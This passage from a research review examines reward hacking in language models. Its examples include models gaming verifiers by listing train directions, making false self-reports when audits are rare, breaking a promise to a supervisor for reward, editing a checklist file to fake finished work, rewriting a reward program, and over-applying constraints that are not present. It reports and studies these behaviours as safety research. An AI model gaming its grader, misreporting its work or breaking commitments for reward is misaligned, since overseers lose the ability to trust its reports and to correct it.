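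Yang and colleagues next added cues that suggest programming, such as a code notebook header, to the maths questions. These cues produced almost no unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The largest difference was 5.2 points, for a line that normally begins a Python script, but that line had already made a 3.4-point difference before training.

There were two possible reasons. The model's accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths had stayed between 45% and 50%. It may therefore not have learned to use Python well enough for a cue to trigger it. Or the programming cues may have been too weakly associated with Python. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the two kinds of questions. The table gives the range of changes in unnecessary tool use, in percentage points:

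| Type of cue | Added to factual questions: extra searches on maths | Added to maths questions: extra Python use on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests searching | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Suggests programming | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The effect was large only when training had improved the model's performance with the tool and the cue suggested that tool. A programming cue added to factual questions predicted the need to search as reliably as a search cue did, but the model barely learned it. Associations from earlier training seem to make some cues much easier to learn than others.

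Finally, Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction signaled a factual question. When 80% of the training questions containing it were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. They call this a threshold, but they tested only one cue, with one training run at each level, so its exact position is uncertain.

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here the model still clearly used the shortcut when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions. This is probably largely because a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily can still give the right answer. Adding counterexamples to the training data will therefore do little if the shortcut earns full reward on them too. The model also trained for only 30 steps, which gave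 it little time to learn from small differences.

### Does competence breed shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues conclude that competence and vulnerability to shortcuts go together, so agents may become more vulnerable as they improve. Their results support a narrower claim, because they compared only two tools, one that the model learned to use and one that it didn't. The tools were also used for different tasks and differed in how much they helped.

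The last difference may be the most important. Training raised accuracy on the factual test questions from about 25% to 55%, so GRPO had many rewarded searches to reinforce. But the untrained model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath test questions and 90% of those in GSM8K, and training did not raise these figures. If Python seldom made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, GRPO would have reinforced its use only weakly, with or without a cue. On this account, even an agent already expert with a tool would not form the shortcut unless using the tool earned it more reward in training.

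A direct test would use maths questions that the model can rarely solve without Python, such as multiplying very long numbers. If the programming cues then triggered Python on factual questions, the original result would not depend on anything specific to searching. Measuring the shortcut throughout a longer run would show whether it keeps growing as the model becomes more skilled. It might stop growing, because once every attempt at a question succeeds, all the advantages for that question are zero.

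The Atari results don't show a consistent link between an agent's original score and how much it loses. In Pong, IMPALA had the lowest original score of the three methods in the table and lost the least, but in Freeway it had the highest original score and lost nothing. Goal misgeneralization is also partly linked to competence by definition, since an agent that can't reach the end of a level can't competently run past the coin.

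Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by giving the model a second score. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 points. A correct answer with two unnecessary searches then earned 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. The increase in searches caused by the cues fell to between 0 and 0.3 points.

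Accuracy on the maths tests generally held up or improved, but those tests never required searching, so a model that had stopped searching would have produced the same result. It is therefore important to check that the model still searches when a factual question requires it. Like the rule checkers described earlier, this method also requires the designers to know which decision to supervise.

### Random rewards and existing habits

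Training can also strengthen a habit that the reward does not favour at all. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems but decided each reward by a virtual coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard problem set, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

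Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no means of running it. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With random rewards, the share containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

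That is a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half the total. The calculation assumes that code works equally well on problems the model used to solve in words. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so whether strengthening a habit helps depends on the model.

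Random rewards favour no answer on average, so Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthened habit to the side effect of GRPO's cap mentioned earlier. If the cap stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20% at a time, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its cap of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. The cap therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. When Shao and colleagues removed it, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

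*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this explanation. It finds that the cap makes the model's output less varied but is too weak to teach the model anything useful by itself. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The paper argues that a more accurate model is harmed less by random rewards because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

The Qwen model may also have seen the test problems before. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the model was trained on newly generated calculations and improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored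 answers. Retrieval would be another existing habit, though a much less useful one on new problems.

Neither code nor memorized problems can explain every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although it almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), spurious rewards also helped OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. OLMo-2's developers have published copies of the model saved throughout its training. Early copies learned little even from correct rewards. Copies from late in the main training phase learned well from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after the model had begun a further training phase on more carefully chosen data.

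To separate the effect of the model from that of its answers, Mao and colleagues took two of these copies, one from the end of the main phase and one from early in the next, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. On answers written by the earlier copy, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The second comparison is much weaker evidence because one run out of 16 rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

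The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy still improved greatly in some runs, rising from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best one. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model evidently had a relevant skill that the instruction could bring out and the random updates could sometimes strengthen.

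However, the average effect of random rewards varied widely across twelve copies from the later phase, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. *Checking the Checkers* considers the explanation still open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and caps. In all of them, though, what a model had learned earlier strongly affected the result. A rise in reward or accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model learned its new behaviour from the reward.

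### Habits learned from documents

Many of a language model's defaults come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents that discuss specification gaming without demonstrating it makes the model more prone to it. They generated two sets of these documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as often gaming its reward and the other describing it as never doing so.

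Hu and colleagues continued training several pretrained models on documents saying either that Claude games its reward or that it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that encouraged them to game the stated objective, for instance by exaggerating a phone's merits in a review. The largest model did so in 4.7% of cases without the documents, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. For Haiku, a smaller model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. The first set caused no increase in one of the other models, and the second set caused no decrease in another.

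These changes are modest, and another model judged the answers using criteria that were sometimes vague, such as whether the language was too complex. The experiment also used 92 to 150 million tokens of text on a single theme, so it doesn't show how much a few such documents would matter in ordinary pretraining. But the models received no reward for gaming the tasks and saw no examples of it, so the documents' descriptions of Claude are the most likely cause.

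Later, more realistic training in how to be a helpful assistant removed much of the effect. The models no longer showed the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that graded their code. Smaller differences sometimes remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after training on example answers. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself, so its existing habits affect what it learns from.

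In another experiment, the researchers trained models on examples of helpful answers, after which the models hardly ever reasoned about maximizing reward. They then used reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged specification gaming. All the models began to game the task more, but those trained earlier on documents about Claude gaming its reward reasoned about maximizing reward substantially more often than the others. The documents had left a tendency that no longer showed up in ordinary tests but that a new reward could still strengthen.

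## Not knowing the rule versus gaming the reward

Suppose the trained office assistant books a room without asking the room's owner, and the verifier gives full reward. The assistant may not know that colleagues ask first. It may know the custom from its training text but not connect it with the booking page. Or it may know that the owner expects a message and skip the message because only the calendar affects its score. The calendar looks the same in all three cases. Telling the assistant the rule would solve the problem if it didn't know the rule, and perhaps if it had failed to apply it, but an assistant that works for the score would still skip the message.

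### When a missed rule is specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that scores well on the literal objective but misses its intent. This definition covers all three cases because it refers only to the designer's intent, so what the agent knew or wanted doesn't matter.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal version in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which correspond to the observed and hidden rewards here. For a policy π, let *J*(observed, π) and *J*(hidden, π) be its average scores. The observed reward is *hackable* within a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

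*J*(observed, π′) > *J*(observed, π) and *J*(hidden, π′) < *J*(hidden, π)

An observed reward is hackable within a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the observed reward while lowering the hidden one. If no such pair of policies exists, the observed reward is unhackable within that set.

We can compare three policies in two offices. In the first office, one owner in five refuses when asked, but nobody cancels a booking. In the second, owners always agree when asked but cancel half of the bookings made without asking.

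| Policy | First office, observed | First office, hidden | Second office, observed | Second office, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botches the form | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then books | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Books directly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first office, switching from asking to booking directly raises the observed reward from 0.8 to 1 but lowers the hidden reward from 0.8 to 0, so the reward is hackable. An agent that goes from botched forms to direct bookings never makes this switch. Its observed reward rises from 0 to 1 while its hidden reward stays at 0, so it loses nothing the designers valued. The reward is still hackable, because hackability depends on which policies are possible, not on which ones an agent went through.

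In the second office, the two rewards don't rank any two of the three policies in opposite orders. But an agent in training mixes behaviours. It might ask in 40% of attempts and botch the form in the rest, averaging 0.4 on both rewards. If it then switches to always booking directly, its observed reward rises to 0.5 and its hidden reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore hackable here too, even though asking every time earns the most.

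Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is nearly unavoidable. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions probabilistically, the observed reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the hidden reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same average score. Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable, so knowing that a reward is hackable isn't enough to predict what training will produce. In the second office, for example, an agent that explored enough would end up asking. Restricting the set of policies can help. If the booking system rejects any booking without the owner's approval, direct booking no longer works, and the two rewards agree for every mixture of the other two policies.

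Agents can miss a rule without gaming the specification. The networks in NormGym that stood still to avoid penalties scored badly on the observed reward, so they just failed. The CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin also lost reward, so its failure was goal misgeneralization. But in Boat Race, going back and forth over an arrow earned as much reward as completing laps, so it was gaming regardless of what the agent understood about the task.

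Gaming can also start by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, who trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model answered a question and then reported whether its answer was correct, and audits were rare. The models made some false reports by chance, were rewarded, and made more. For example, suppose a report of "correct" earns 1 point, admitting an error earns nothing, and a false report loses 5 points if an audit catches it. If 5% of answers are audited, a false report earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7 points on average. Admitting the error scores better only when more than one answer in six is audited.

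*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which covers the same four kinds of loophole, adds that a model's ordinary performance score sometimes held steady or improved as it used the shortcut more often. IBM Research calls the behaviour deceptive. Some of the models may be deceptive, but a model that found the shortcut by chance and was then rewarded for it would also produce false reports, even if it did not know they were false.

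### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Sometimes the designers state what they want, but the verifier doesn't check for it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead restated the given directions, answering in effect that train0 goes east.

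A verifier that only compares the answer with the listed trains accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of train directions. To separate them, Helff and colleagues renamed the objects, so that train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1, and left the colours and other attributes alone. The rule still gives the right directions after renaming, but the list fails because the renamed puzzle has no train0. An answer that passes the original check but fails after renaming counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

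Helff and colleagues tested 14 models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on 1,000 puzzles. The table shows some of the results for the 250 hardest. The last column adds the genuine rules and the shortcuts, which gives the score the original check alone would have produced.

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | General rule | Shortcut | Original check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
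| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumably not | 2% | 0% | 2% |

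With the original check alone, GPT-5 nano would have beaten the much stronger GPT-5 by 77% to 50%, although nano rarely found a general rule. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini better at finding rules but also led to more shortcuts.

Only models trained with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program computes by checking the answer) took the shortcut, but not all of them did. OLMo-3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter version had such training and never took it, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took it 13 times across all the puzzles. Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts, so the overall trend towards more shortcuts on harder puzzles largely reflects one model's behaviour.

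A training experiment gives better evidence that the verifier is responsible. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward under the original check and the other under the renaming check, with a maximum of 10 points. For the first copy, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original check kept rising while the score under the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the gap in the first run was large and kept growing. The stricter check prevented the shortcut from developing, but the experiment didn't test whether it would also remove a shortcut that a model had already learned.

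Helff and colleagues write that the behaviour is "not a failure of understanding". Some evidence supports this. The prompt called for a rule, and GPT-5 mini at high effort wrote genuine rules for nearly all the easier puzzles, so it could follow the instruction. Some shortcuts even had the form of a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which it identified by name. Helff and colleagues suspect that training creates pressure to conceal such exploits. But the original check also accepts an undisguised list, so a simpler explanation is that the model was following the required format.

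But the models took the shortcut mostly where they couldn't find the rule. GPT-5 nano solved 99% of the most basic puzzles properly and took no shortcuts on them. On the hardest puzzles, it could earn reward by listing the trains when it had no rule to offer. In an appendix, Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent the task's objective less well, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim. They also acknowledge that the renaming test can't show whether a model reasoned explicitly about the shortcut.

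The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim. The experiments establish gaming by outcome, but a model could list the trains to get the reward, because it interprets the task as allowing a list, or because training made lists a habit. An experiment could narrow down the cause by stating in the prompt, much like a rule card, that a list of individual trains is not an acceptable answer. If a model still produced lists, ignorance of the requirement couldn't be the reason.

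### Walk or drive to the car wash?

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many language models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a test of 53 models, only five gave the right answer consistently.

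Answering "walk" in this test is a mistake but not specification gaming, because no reward favours that answer. The test is a useful comparison because the prompt doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash, yet a model that can explain what a car wash is has presumably learned this.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may correctly answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to have the car at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to such questions. To tell which, they ask a second question without that constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answers "drive" again was not using the constraint.

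They built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, for example, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. Let *a* be how often a model chooses the cautious action (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and *r* how often it chooses that action when the constraint is absent. Then

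selectivity = *a* − *r*

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always walks. But a test with only the first question in each pair would give full marks to the model that always drives.

| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
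| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but applied absent ones in 18% of answers, so it ranked first on the ordinary questions and fourth when both kinds of error counted. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the study used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep in the test.

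Models still missed many constraints that require an object to be at the destination, like the one in the original question. Across the ten models, the cautious answer was correct but not given in 27% of these cases, compared with at most 8% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

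Li, Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason in tests of seven open models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the log-odds of walking, which are positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. They did this for a trip to a car wash, where driving is always right, and a trip to a coffee shop, where the distance should matter. The two curves had nearly the same shape, with the car wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount. If a model treated bringing the car as a strict requirement, its answer about the car wash would not change with distance.

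GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that usually got the car wash right, largely because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its log-odds of walking were only +0.9. The car wash lowered them by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6, which corresponds to an 83% chance of driving. The other six models started with a stronger preference for walking, so a similar or even larger shift didn't switch them to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The requirement thus influenced every model's answer but didn't determine it, much as a fixed penalty discourages a violation without ruling it out.

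Prompts that told the models to think harder about requirements helped little. Of twelve planned comparisons, covering three prompts on four models, only one showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Another prompt, which asked the models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's rate of applying constraints that weren't there by 31 percentage points.

#### Is the constraint inside the model?

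Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a linear probe on the internal activations of two open models to predict whether a constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the signal it detected was only weakly related to how strongly either model preferred the right answer.

They then used *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another. They copied from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that described the same scenario without stating it. In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average preference for the right answer from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In scenarios where the constraint was absent, it lowered the odds of the right answer only from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1. That drop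 should have been much larger if the patch had simply carried over the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect.

The paper's title therefore suits Qwen3-14B better than GPT-OSS-20B. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and because the patch failed, it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B could use the constraint. Li, Krishnan and Padman note that patching several layers at once might work where patching one didn't. The probe may also have picked up other differences between the prompts. The scenarios came from an older benchmark, and *The Model Says Walk* found that only 4 of the 100 pairs it audited from that benchmark differed by a minimal edit.

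The behavioural results also conflict. According to Li, Krishnan and Padman, 7 of 14 models tended to over-apply constraints, while GPT-5.4 was balanced and GPT-OSS-120B tended to miss them. In *The Model Says Walk*, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Grading may explain part of this difference. The language model Qwen3-32B graded the answers in *The Model Says Walk* and in the older benchmark, where it was given the hidden constraint. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave another judge the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in scenarios where the constraint was absent. If Qwen3-32B was also given the constraint in *The Model Says Walk*, that study's counts of over-applied constraints are too high.

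The office assistant could also over-apply the rule by messaging somebody before every booking. If its designers test it only on rooms that have owners, it will seem to have learned the rule. They also need to test it on rooms without owners to find out whether it has.

### Working for the grader

An agent that pursues its score is hard to recognize when the score rewards what the designers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished pursuing the score from doing what the designers want by changing what a model believed. They define *reward-seeking* as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the *grader* rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a verifier.

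They could not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. Instead, they trained the model on invented articles, textbooks and papers that treated the preferences as fact. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the opposite. Højmark and colleagues then asked both copies to write code and computed

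grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader dislikes them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%. The gap is +50 points, in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would show a gap of −50. If the documents only drew attention to comprehensions, both copies would use them more and the gap would be about zero.

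The method worked on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to game its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

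They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, though more strongly on some tasks than on others. The gap stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, so the model had not become more obedient in general.

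The most telling test concerns honesty. The model first has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the same study, report how often the model broke its promise:

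| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Not knowing the rule can't explain the late result, because the model had made the promise itself. It was also able to keep the promise, and did so in 91% of cases when it believed that honesty earned reward. It often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model that knows a rule and breaks it for the score. The evidence comes from one company's training run, though, and safety training might have changed the outcome.

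Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can game its reward without seeking it. For example, it may habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour earns reward. Such a model is difficult to correct by further training, because a penalty for breaking promises may teach it only that this particular grader marks down broken promises.

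It is unclear how common the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a short course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study. But it agrees with the train puzzles, where the only Olmo 3 model to take any shortcuts was the version with longer training, which took a few. The effect may depend on the amount of reinforcement learning or the kinds of tasks it includes.

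#### Why varied training might favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a simple mathematical model, proposed the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still win if the training was correspondingly more varied.

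Training in many environments can favor a general strategy over a trick that works in only one, even if the trick starts out far more common. Suppose the trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy, which is to work out what the grader checks, and each update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1 if the strategy works in that environment. After 100 updates in the trick's environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 100 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, the trick's weight grows during only 10 of them, by a factor of about 2.6. The general strategy's weight grows by a factor of about 13,800 and ends up about five times the trick's.

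However, doing what the designers intend is also a general strategy, and it grows just as fast wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grading is wrong. Variety can therefore explain why narrow tricks lose, but not why reward-seeking beats doing what the designers intend. Grading errors may explain that, as may how common each strategy was before training.

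### Exploration can find loopholes too

If an agent misses a rule because it never tries the right behaviour, more exploration may help, but it may also lead the agent to a loophole. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) let language models practise a task several times within one conversation, without changing the models' parameters. After each attempt, they showed the model its reward and, if the reward was low, prompted the model to reflect on how to do better.

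In one task, the model had a checklist of research work that it hadn't completed, and it could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist file to make the work look finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2% of the conversations that allowed practice. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference, because its true rate on separate attempts is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would succeed in at most about 0.3% of cases. GPT-4o did it in 0.2% of single attempts. With practice, the other models did it at rates of up to 97%, and more capable models tended to find the exploit sooner.

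The models could not succeed honestly at this task because the instructions stated that it was too late to finish the work. A model that reported the truth received a low reward and another request to improve. The result therefore shows that models can find a rare exploit through practice, but not that they prefer exploits to honest solutions. Reflection alone never led to success in the most extreme task, in which a model could rewrite the program that computed its reward.

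McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at a series of such tasks, each requiring more serious gaming than the last. Two of the three models trained on attempts made with practice later rewrote their reward program in a few cases, without any practice during the test. None of the three models trained on single attempts did so, but two of those training runs had stopped early for lack of successful examples, so those two models had also had less training in gaming.

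An office assistant with more attempts and time to reflect might learn that asking the owner prevents cancellations. It might also learn that it can mark the booking as approved by the owner without asking. If the verifier accepts both, the reward gives the assistant no reason to prefer asking.
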